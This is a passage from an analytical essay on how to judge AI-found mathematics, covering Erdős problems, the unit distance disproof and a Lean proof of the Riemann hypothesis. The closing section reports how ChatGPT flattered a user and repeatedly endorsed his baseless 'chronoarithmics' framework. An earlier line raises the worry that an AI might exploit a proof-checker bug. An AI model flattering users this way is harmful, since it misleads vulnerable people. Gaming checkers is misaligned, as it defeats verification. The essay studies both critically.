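Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he also called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting", which he would not say of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Terence Tao of the University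 of California, Los Angeles, noticed that the proof implicitly linked whole numbers with probability after all.

### What the chains proved next

The follow-up paper, written by eight mathematicians including Lichtman and Tao, supports the comparison with a chess opening. The same method gives a short new proof that no primitive set has a larger total weight than the primes, whose total is about 1.637. It also settles another conjecture from 1966, Erdős problem 1217, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and proves a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long regarded as a master theorem for the area. In the revised form, roughly, among primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors, all drawn from a given list of odd primes, the set of numbers with exactly k such factors has the largest total.

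The chains also apply beyond whole numbers. If one starts from a product of N different primes and divides out a random prime at each step, the argument gives Sperner's theorem, which limits how many subsets of an N-element set one can choose so that none contains another. For N = 4 the limit is 6. Other mathematicians noticed versions for polynomials over finite fields and for permutations.

In Kitcher's terms, this is an argument pattern with clear blanks: an ordering, a rule for moving down it and a weight. Anyone who fills them in then has to show that no element receives more than its weight from the elements above it. The pattern is strict because this inequality can fail. The method can't yet be applied to a related Erdős problem about sets of real numbers that only approximately avoid dividing one another, because nobody has found a suitable ordering. It also gives a bound of Felix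 Behrend's only up to a constant factor, whereas other methods give the best constant.

The result improved one number, from 1.399 to 1, but the method settled much of what people wanted to know about primitive sets. The case that the method introduced a new concept is weaker, since Markov chains and the von Mangoldt function are more than a century old, and mathematicians had used random chains to prove Sperner's theorem long before. The combination was new, and it seems that nobody had tried it since 1935.

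People and models both helped extend the method. GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs for problems 1196 and 1217 without human help. People contributed the downward chain for the theorem about the primes. Alexeev and colleagues then wrote and checked the final proofs and stated the general pattern.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

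The grid does well because some distances occur in many directions. A point in a large grid has 8 others at squared distance 5, 16 at squared distance 65 and 32 at squared distance 1,105. These squared distances are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count. The count doubles because each of these primes splits into two factors when grid points are treated as complex numbers a + bi. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, both with squared length 65. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid has to grow to fit the longer distance, so the gain per point slowly shrinks.

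The model used a larger number system. In the system of numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3, for example, each number is still a point in the plane but has four whole-number coordinates instead of two, so the system has degree 4. In such a system of degree D, a suitable prime can split into D/2 pairs of factors, doubling the count D/2 times.

In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, 2026), Tao roughly estimates how many pairs of points lie at the same distance. With t primes of size about T, there are 2^(Dt/2) displacements of the same length, and the set needs n points, where n is about T^(Dt/2). The number of pairs at that distance is about n^(1 + log 2/log T). Erdős kept D fixed, so he could enlarge the set only by using more primes, which makes T grow. The exponent then falls from 1.15 at T = 100 to 1.05 at T = 1,000,000, and tends towards 1 as T grows further. If D grows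 while the primes stay fixed, the exponent does not fall.

The calculation leaves out losses that also grow with D, because points in a system of high degree can be too sparse and unique factorization can fail. The model controlled these losses with Golod–Shafarevich towers, sequences of number systems known since the 1960s, but they still make the real gain much smaller than the estimate. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) and further improvements had raised the exponent to about 1.0358 by July.

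The disproof is correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes only two older published results.

### First judgements of the disproof

The *Remarks* includes individual comments from the nine mathematicians who wrote it, so it is an unusually good record of early judgement. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thought some people would be slightly disappointed by how little the disproof revealed, since it contained no powerful new geometric tools. But he expected number theorists to look at other open problems in discrete geometry, and was sure the ideas would have a major impact there.

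Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalize the grid to other number systems, and let their degree grow while keeping the primes small. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if anyone had asked them to look for one.

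They also explained why nobody had. Most people believed Erdős. Will Sawin pointed out that any fixed number system gives essentially the same bound as the ordinary grid, so nothing suggested that a higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample among systems of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic".

Sawin was the most specific about where else the construction might work. He considered two closely related problems, the unit distance problem in three dimensions and the question of how few different distances n points can have, and found serious obstacles to both. Each suitable prime factor doubles the count in the unit distance problem, but in the question about different distances, a prime factor of size p improves the bound only by a factor of about 1 + 1/p (1.01 for p = 101), which is too little to make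 up for the losses.

### A second conjecture falls

About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom and Sawin, working with Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov, disproved another famous conjecture, about the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a set. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 different sums and 7 different products. The sum-product conjecture was that for any large set, at least one of these two counts is close to the square of the set's size. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) constructs sets of real numbers for which both counts are below |A|^(2−c), where |A| is the size of the set and c is a small positive constant.

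Their sets use units, which are the whole numbers in a number system that have whole-number reciprocals in the same system. Among ordinary integers only 1 and −1 qualify, but once we allow √2, so does 3 + 2√2, because (3 + 2√2)(3 − 2√2) = 1. Systems of high degree have enough units to fill a box in many dimensions. Multiplying two units from the box gives relatively few new ones, which keeps the number of products small. Multiplying a box of whole numbers by these units doesn't spread it out too far, which keeps the number of sums small. With ordinary integers one has to use a geometric progression instead, and its terms are too far apart.

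The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* says that people adapted the core technique of OpenAI's proof. The paper itself describes a looser connection. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture inspired the use of number systems of growing degree, which was the main idea carried over, but the new construction needed far less number theory. Apart from one lemma suggested by GPT-5.5 Pro, people came up with almost all the ideas. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the necessary ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find.

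### Naming the principle

On 1 June Cosmin Pohoata of Emory University announced a third disproof and named the principle. Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, calls using more primes "horizontal amplification" and raising the degree "vertical amplification". He disproved the conjecture that, apart from certain special forms, a polynomial in two variables takes nearly n² values when each variable ranges over n numbers. His counterexample is x + y + (x − y)².

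After rescaling, this polynomial's values, when divided by a chosen prime, always leave the same remainder as some square. For the prime 5, that allows only 0, 1 and 4, three of the five possible remainders. In a number system of degree d where 5 splits completely, this restriction applies d times independently. For d = 10, only 0.6¹⁰ of the possibilities remain, or about 0.6 per cent.

Tao's post places three constructions for the unit distance problem on one scale. An intermediate construction, from Anthropic's AI model Mythos, needs less number theory.

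| Construction | Primes | Degree | Pairs at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | more and more | fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | more and more | growing | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI | fixed | growing | n^(1 + c) |

Tao could easily imagine people or AI finding the Mythos construction first, as a natural change to Erdős's, and reaching OpenAI's from there.

Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026) also used the method in *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*. They showed that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are sets of n points in which every subset of at least n^(1−δ) points contains an isosceles triangle, confirming a conjecture Erdős made in 1980. The joint paper grew out of a related result about repeated distances that Sungchul Lee had independently found using ChatGPT. In November, *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces*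 (2026) applied ideas from the unit distance and sum-product disproofs to a question in harmonic analysis, the study of waves and frequencies. This is the clearest sign so far that the method is useful outside combinatorics.

Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved that the sum-product construction can't produce counterexamples inside any single number system. The construction therefore works only if the degree grows, and the conjecture may still hold for ordinary integers.

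The disproof itself answers one question and has few direct consequences, but the method behind it, vertical amplification, has had a much wider reach. The method is also strict enough to fail on Sawin's two problems. The concept is harder to credit to the model, because earlier researchers had used the same kind of tower to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres, and Pohoata stated the principle in general terms.

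Bloom correctly forecast a major impact, though he and Sawin helped bring it about. Sawin's list of obstacles was also correct, but it did not include the sum-product conjecture, and someone who judged the method only by the two most closely related problems would have called it narrow. Gowers's short list of hints did not imply that the method was narrow either. The length of such a list measures how hard a proof is to find, and an idea that is easy to describe to an expert can still be useful in many places.

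Both methods also came with solutions to well-known problems, so dozens of capable people read them immediately. Most new frameworks lack this advantage, and Grassmann had to wait decades for such readers.

### Has an AI proposed a framework?

Each model used its method to solve a single problem and did not present it as a framework. People later extracted a pattern from each method that could apply to many problems. Several observers said during 2026 that AI had not yet gone further than this.

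In February the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told the *New York Times* that he had not seen a plausible example of a language model producing "a truly new idea or a fundamentally new concept", according to heise online's *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?* In an Epoch AI interview that predates both proofs, Litt said that models had not really succeeded on problems that required creativity. He added that the line between applying a known technique and developing a new one is not sharp, since a new technique is arguably a hundred existing things put together. In late May François Charton, an engineer at the AI company AxiomMath, told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

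In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divided AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and put the unit distance disproof in the second group. It said that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. The same month, Gowers observed, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), that the most notable results by language models tended to be examples or counterexamples.

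Hairer's remark needs qualifying after the spring, because the von Mangoldt chains were a new idea by most standards, even though their parts were old. The August statement fits both cases, and so do the strongest claims on the other side when traced to their sources. Physics World, quoting OpenAI's announcement, reports the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". In the *Remarks*, the source of that quotation, Shankar also describes the proof as loosely a generalization of Erdős's own. OpenAI claimed that its model had brought ideas from algebraic number theory to a geometric question. Neither Shankar nor OpenAI said that the model had built a new theory.

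Some evidence also suggests that other systems could have found the central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a team of agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, arrived at the same overall design in 15 rounds of exploration. But the researchers chose the problem after the disproof was public, so this does not show that the system would have chosen the problem itself.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The release makes it hard to argue that AI successes are isolated, but the number of solved problems is weak evidence about frameworks. A definition that helped prove results in thirty of the papers would be better evidence. Someone could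 search for one, because about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). Compression scores are meant to reward this kind of search for shared patterns.

Results from November no longer fit Gowers's description. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) covers an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. The lower bound applies to every possible method, so a clever example can't establish it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same month was not a counterexample either.

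These are still answers to existing questions, so they do not by themselves refute the August statement about frameworks. One of the proofs may contain a general method that nobody has yet extracted, as the unit distance proof did until Pohoata named the principle twelve days after the announcement. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) is the obvious place to look. It describes a matching pair of bounds for the Fourier transform, a basic tool for splitting signals into frequencies. If one line of reasoning gives the lower bounds for both matrices and the Fourier transform, it would be a stronger candidate for an AI-made framework than either of the methods from the spring.

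## The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of computer code, so nobody could read it right away, as specialists could with the two proofs from that spring. Within a day, people using proof-checking programs had confirmed that it is correct, but by early December they had only begun to work out whether its ideas are useful for anything else.

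### The hypothesis

The zeta function adds up the reciprocals of the whole numbers, each raised to a power s:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2 the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains how Leonhard Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. Multiplying out the factors gives the term 1/nˢ exactly once for each whole number n, because each n is a product of primes in only one way. So the function carries information about the primes even though it is defined without them.

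The sum is finite only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers s. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that those other zeros all have real part 1/2.

The zeros control how irregular the primes are. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard smooth estimate gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If a zero had real part 0.9, the error for primes up to x would sometimes be as large as roughly x^0.9. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √x. *The Riemann Hypothesis Part 1* (2019) sums up the hypothesis's consequences by saying that primes are "distributed as nicely as they could be". The generalized hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same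 role for primes in a progression, such as those that end in 7.

### What the checks established

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved both hypotheses with the company's model Claude. He released 175,187 files of Lean code and no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

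The communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

The statement of the hypothesis was in Mathlib long before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A bug in the checking software was a more serious worry. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had just finished a checker that had itself been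 proved unable to accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

These checks establish that the last line follows from the axioms. They don't identify which of the 819,000 theorems contain an idea, and the proof would have passed them even if every step had been a trick that works only once. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalized mathematics: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

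Proving the hypothesis still has wide consequences, because thousands of published results assume it. One example is Robin's inequality, which sets an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of any number above 5,040. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,877. Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, proves the inequality for every such number. But any other proof of the hypothesis would have the same consequences, so they don't show whether this one introduced a general method.

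### One hard estimate

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into an estimate for sums over primes, the arithmetic used to obtain the estimate, and the analysis used to derive the theorem from it.

The sums weight powers of primes by the von Mangoldt function Λ(n), as the proof about primitive sets did. The basic one is

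G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs up to y and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last two terms remove the part of the sum that grows smoothly. For y = 10 the sum is 9.114 and the smooth part is 7.254, so G(10) is about 1.861 after rounding. Nearly all of that is a constant, log 2π, or 1.838. The remaining 0.023 comes from the zeros of the zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this remainder stays within about 0.046 × √y of zero, which is 0.146 for y = 10. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like y^0.6, and for large enough y the remainder would leave that band.

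Alpöge's proof only has to show that, for every small ε, such sums stay below roughly y^(1/2+ε) throughout some stretches of numbers, and that these stretches occur as far out as one likes. It needs no matching lower limit because the zeta function has no zeros on the real line between 0 and 1, so each zero that matters contributes a wave that rises as well as falls. The proof then uses the Mellin transform, which separates the waves by how fast they grow, to rule out any zero with real part above 1/2. These zeros also come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so a zero with real part 0.4 would need a partner with real part 0.6, and 1/2 is the only real part left.

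This analysis is the easy part. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, covers it in seven of about 700 pages and devotes almost all the rest to the estimate.

The idea behind the estimate comes from Stepanov's method, which proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. If a polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at each of N points, then mN is at most D, so N is at most D/m. Raising m faster than D therefore gives a better bound on the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times at a point. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of how the two got around this. They imitated repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries.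 Claude suggested making the chain about √x links long for a sum over primes up to x.

Liu's version makes it easier to see what the length of the chain does. Let R measure how far the sum over primes exceeds its expected value, on a suitable scale, and let m be the number of links. Liu constructs a large collection of symmetric functions and bounds the volume they span, on a logarithmic scale, from above and below. The collection nearly fills the space it lies in. If it filled the space completely, the two bounds would give, per function,

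A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I,

where A is a large common term and L and I are error terms. The A's cancel, leaving mR ≤ 4L + 2I. Each link has counted the same excess once more, so dividing by m shrinks the bound on R. Liu sets m to √x rounded up to a power of two, which is 1,024 when x is a million, and this is where the square root in the estimate comes from.

### First judgements of its reach

On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ordered them by how well people had digested them and put this one last. Digesting a correct proof means turning it into ideas that people understand and can reuse. On a very early reading, the proof seemed to him to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body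 of theorems and conjectures that connect number theory with highly symmetric functions.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects press comments from several number theorists. Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed in *Scientific American* what its new ideas could open up for number theory if the proof held. Nuccio and Tao were describing what went into the proof, which a reader can partly learn by searching the code for familiar names. Pasten and Pagano had a harder task, because hardly anyone had yet extracted the new ideas from the proof.

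The neuroscientist Tony Zador reports a less enthusiastic view in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and that many of them have called proofs like this one sterile. Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second may describe what happened, because theta lifts and Stepanov's method come from different parts of number theory. The lack of a new kind of mathematics is also only weak evidence that the method is narrow, because the proof about primitive sets combined two old tools, and people soon used the combination on several other problems.

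Alpöge made the most specific forecast, that with more time the method would also prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers the zeta functions of larger number systems. He was partly right within nine days, when Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released preprints on 29 November that extend the method to two large families of these systems, the totally real fields and the CM fields. McBurnett describes AxiomMath's result as conditional, for now, on three published theorems.

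Some of these systems add little. For example, the zeta function for numbers of the form a + b√2 is the ordinary one multiplied by a Dirichlet L-function, so Alpöge's original theorem already covers it. But the zeta function for the system generated by a root of x³ − 4x + 1, which is also totally real, doesn't factor this way.

Liu notes that the two preprints both compare determinants built from theta lifts but otherwise differ substantially. This is some evidence that the strategy is reusable, since two groups made it work in different ways. However, their conclusions are all versions of the same hypothesis. By contrast, within twelve days of the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, people had used its main idea to refute two conjectures that were not about distances.

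### Zador's map of five proofs

Zador wanted to test a remark he often heard from mathematicians, that proofs found with AI draw on more areas of mathematics than human ones. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics and assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. AI systems had helped find two of the proofs, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result on fluid flow. People had found the other three: Fermat's last theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in combinatorics.

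His first measure is the effective number of fields. It is 1 if all the steps lie in one field, N if they are spread evenly over N fields, and less than N if they are spread unevenly. A common formula with these properties is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If half the steps lie in one field and ten other fields have 5 per cent each, the sum is 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275, so the effective number is about 3.6, although the proof uses 11 fields.

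The second measure is the share of links that join different fields, where a link is one step using another. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis scored highest on both measures, with an effective number of 12 and 29 per cent of its links joining different fields.

In this proof, 29 per cent of the links between steps cross from one field to another, which is high compared with the other four proofs but low compared with chance. If steps spread evenly over 12 fields were linked at random, about 92 per cent of the links would cross.

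The labels are also rough. Zador, who warns that he is not a mathematician, labelled each file from its name and the names of the results in it, and labelled two of the proofs more crudely than the rest. A separate map of the same code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, uses a different automatic classifier, which agrees with a language model's reading of a file only about half the time. Labelling errors can make a proof look broader than it is. Suppose every file belongs to the same field, but half of them get random labels from the other 34. About 74 per cent of links between files would then appear to cross fields.

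Even with better labels, these would not measure unifying power. A unifying framework uses a few patterns to reach many conclusions, while a proof can use results from many fields to reach only one. Kan's result about adjoint functors has a short proof whose steps all lie in category theory, so the proof would have an effective number of 1 and no links between fields, yet the result covers free groups, tensor products and much else. A proof that used one result from each of twelve fields could score 12, even if it never combined them in a way that anyone could repeat.

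Zador compares Claude's approach to the chess computer Deep Blue's, which won by searching further than a person could. If he is right, the breadth of the proof is mainly evidence about how Claude searched. A system that knows the literature of every field will use whatever works, including results that a specialist would have avoided by finding a shorter route. But the comparison leaves out Alpöge's guidance. Torres notes that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with OpenAI's October release, most of which came from single prompts. Alpöge says he steered the work to a setting like Stepanov's before Claude outpaced him.

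Still, a connection between two fields is more promising if it is new. Someone could use Zador's map to list pairs of fields that this proof links but that papers rarely cite together, then ask specialists whether any of those links would work in another problem. The measures could be very different for a shorter version of the proof, because they depend on how it is written in Lean.

### A human draft of 940 pages

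On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted another attempt at the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready.

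A group of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that the group found 293 statements that were false as printed. An author can often repair such statements by adding a missing condition. But the group also showed that the whole claim rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis.

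Unlike the correct proof Alpöge had released, which nobody could follow, Masullo's draft was readable, though it did not prove the theorem. A readable failure has some advantages for someone judging ideas. Once the group had isolated the unproved step, mathematicians could consider whether it was a helpful way to restate the problem. They already know many equivalent statements, including Robin's inequality, so another is valuable only if it is easier to attack or connects the problem with something new.

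Critics using AI models took hours to find problems that would previously have taken referees months to find, and Lean settled the status of Alpöge's 17 million lines in about a day. Neither task required judging whether an idea was general.

### From the first proof to the right proof

Tao (2026) had described this situation three months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and making it part of the standard theory. In the last stage, which he calls canonicalization, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest, and also the most valuable because many applications become feasible only afterwards.

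If Tao is right about applications, an early judgement based on a first proof can easily be wrong. The first proof contains whatever its author happened to use, and the reusable idea may be a small part of it. Applying Kitcher's measure requires knowing the argument pattern, which no one can identify by reading 17 million uncommented lines of Lean.

Tao also thinks that AI can make explanations too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and these show readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ones. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This would be too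 strict as a rule about truth, since anyone may now rely on the Riemann hypothesis, but it is more reasonable as a rule about when a proof has finished contributing to mathematics.

Explanations of this proof appeared quickly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems that was about 58 times shorter than the original, and an even shorter edition. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account, and Liu's full written proof followed at the end of the month.

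| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude | 17.4 million lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Rubinstein | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main estimate |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable edition | 300,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact edition | 76,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Adriazola | 73 pages | Steps that it lists as taken on trust |
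| Liu | About 700 pages | Nothing beyond results already in the literature |

Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Liu's paper has since presented the whole argument without referring to the Lean code. But Lean's certificate covers only the code. Torres cites an October paper showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. The new accounts of the Riemann proof could diverge from the code in the same way, so readers still have to check them.

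AI models did much of this work. Rubinstein wrote the guide with three of them, and Liu thanks two for help with drafting, reasoning and checking. McBurnett sees such projects as a sign that AI is proving good at digestion as well as discovery. The projects show that AI can greatly speed up explanation, Tao's third stage. They are weaker evidence about canonicalization, because a proof can be made 58 times shorter without anyone learning which of its definitions belong in a textbook.

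The most recent account, from 2 December, is *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a one-sided bound on an average over primes. Like Rubinstein, Holtz does not prove this arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can thus explain the analytic part of the proof briefly, but the arithmetic part, which contains the chain of theta lifts, still takes Liu about 600 pages.

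If the proof contains a general method, it is probably in those pages. Someone could look for it by checking which properties of the sum over primes the chain depends on. If it depends on only a few, the same comparison of volumes might bound other sums unrelated to zeros of zeta functions, but if it depends on nearly everything special about primes, the method may have little use beyond the Riemann hypothesis and its relatives.

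## A chatbot's endorsement of a user's new mathematics

In May 2025 ChatGPT helped Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, develop what it called a revolutionary mathematical framework. The *New York Times* reported the case that August. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he repeatedly asked whether the ideas were sound. ChatGPT kept telling him they were, and the list of subjects they supposedly covered kept growing. This was a false alarm in the terms used for early judgements, and the surviving transcript shows how it arose.

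### From pi to a framework

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his son and later asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. ChatGPT first gave an ordinary, correct definition. Brooks then asked what mathematicians are finding when they calculate more digits, and remarked that the usual mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that ChatGPT told Brooks he had "pierced the veil" only 36 messages after the question about pi.

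Brooks proposed that numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. According to Futurism's retelling of the *Times* article, he needed another name because "temporal math" was taken. After he and ChatGPT settled on "chronoarithmics", which ChatGPT said hinted at numbers interacting with time, the claims grew quickly.

| May 2025 | What ChatGPT said the framework could do |
|---|---|
| 6–8 | Give a new approach to the knapsack problem, and perhaps explain consciousness and time travel |
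| 8 | Earn licence fees from technology companies and universities |
| 13–15 | Break modern encryption |
| About 18 | Provide the first recorded framework for artificial general intelligence |
| About 24 | Decode a message in radio signals from deep space |

Brooks also applied it to neuroscience and dolphin communication. The speed alone was not a warning sign. Mathematicians extended the method behind the unit distance disproof to two other conjectures within twelve days, but each of those extensions came with a proof.

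### More than fifty requests for a check

Brooks was more careful than the outcome suggests. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

According to transcript extracts in the complaint, Brooks asked ChatGPT on 13 May whether the discovery existed only inside their conversation. ChatGPT replied that he had cracked 1,024-bit keys and built systems that worked in real code, but ChatGPT itself was the source of those claims. It added that his struggle to get the work done "proves it's real". Six days later, when his brother worried about him, ChatGPT treated his doubts as evidence for the theory, listing his requests for peer review and expert opinion among the reasons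 he could not be deluded.

Fifty reassurances of this kind are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Suppose a model endorses every good framework and nine out of ten empty ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a framework is good by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.11 to 1,000. Fifty independent endorsements would multiply the odds by about 194, raising the chance to nearly one in six. But Brooks's fifty came from one system that could draw on its earlier answers to him, so they were far from independent.

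Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole exchange, which ran to more than a million words over some 300 hours. He ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, on one conversation containing more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The complaint reproduces his results:

| Behaviour | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
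| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations, so these figures do not describe the whole exchange. The classifiers also measure flattery without assessing the mathematics, so they might have flagged much the same messages if Brooks had made a real discovery. Still, praise that appears in nearly every message can't help anyone tell a good idea from a bad one.

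### Outside opinions

Brooks also sent screenshots to four old friends for their opinions, and they were enthusiastic but no better able to judge than he was. On ChatGPT's advice he wrote to security agencies and cryptographers, and later to dozens of researchers about the supposed message from space. Almost nobody answered, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that people were silent because the discoveries were so serious.

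Silence from experts is hard to interpret, as Grassmann's case shows. Most people who receive an unsolicited theory will not spend a day on it, whether it is good or bad. One cryptography expert sent Brooks puzzles to solve with the new theory, then also stopped replying. The puzzles were a proper test because ChatGPT had neither chosen them nor written the answers.

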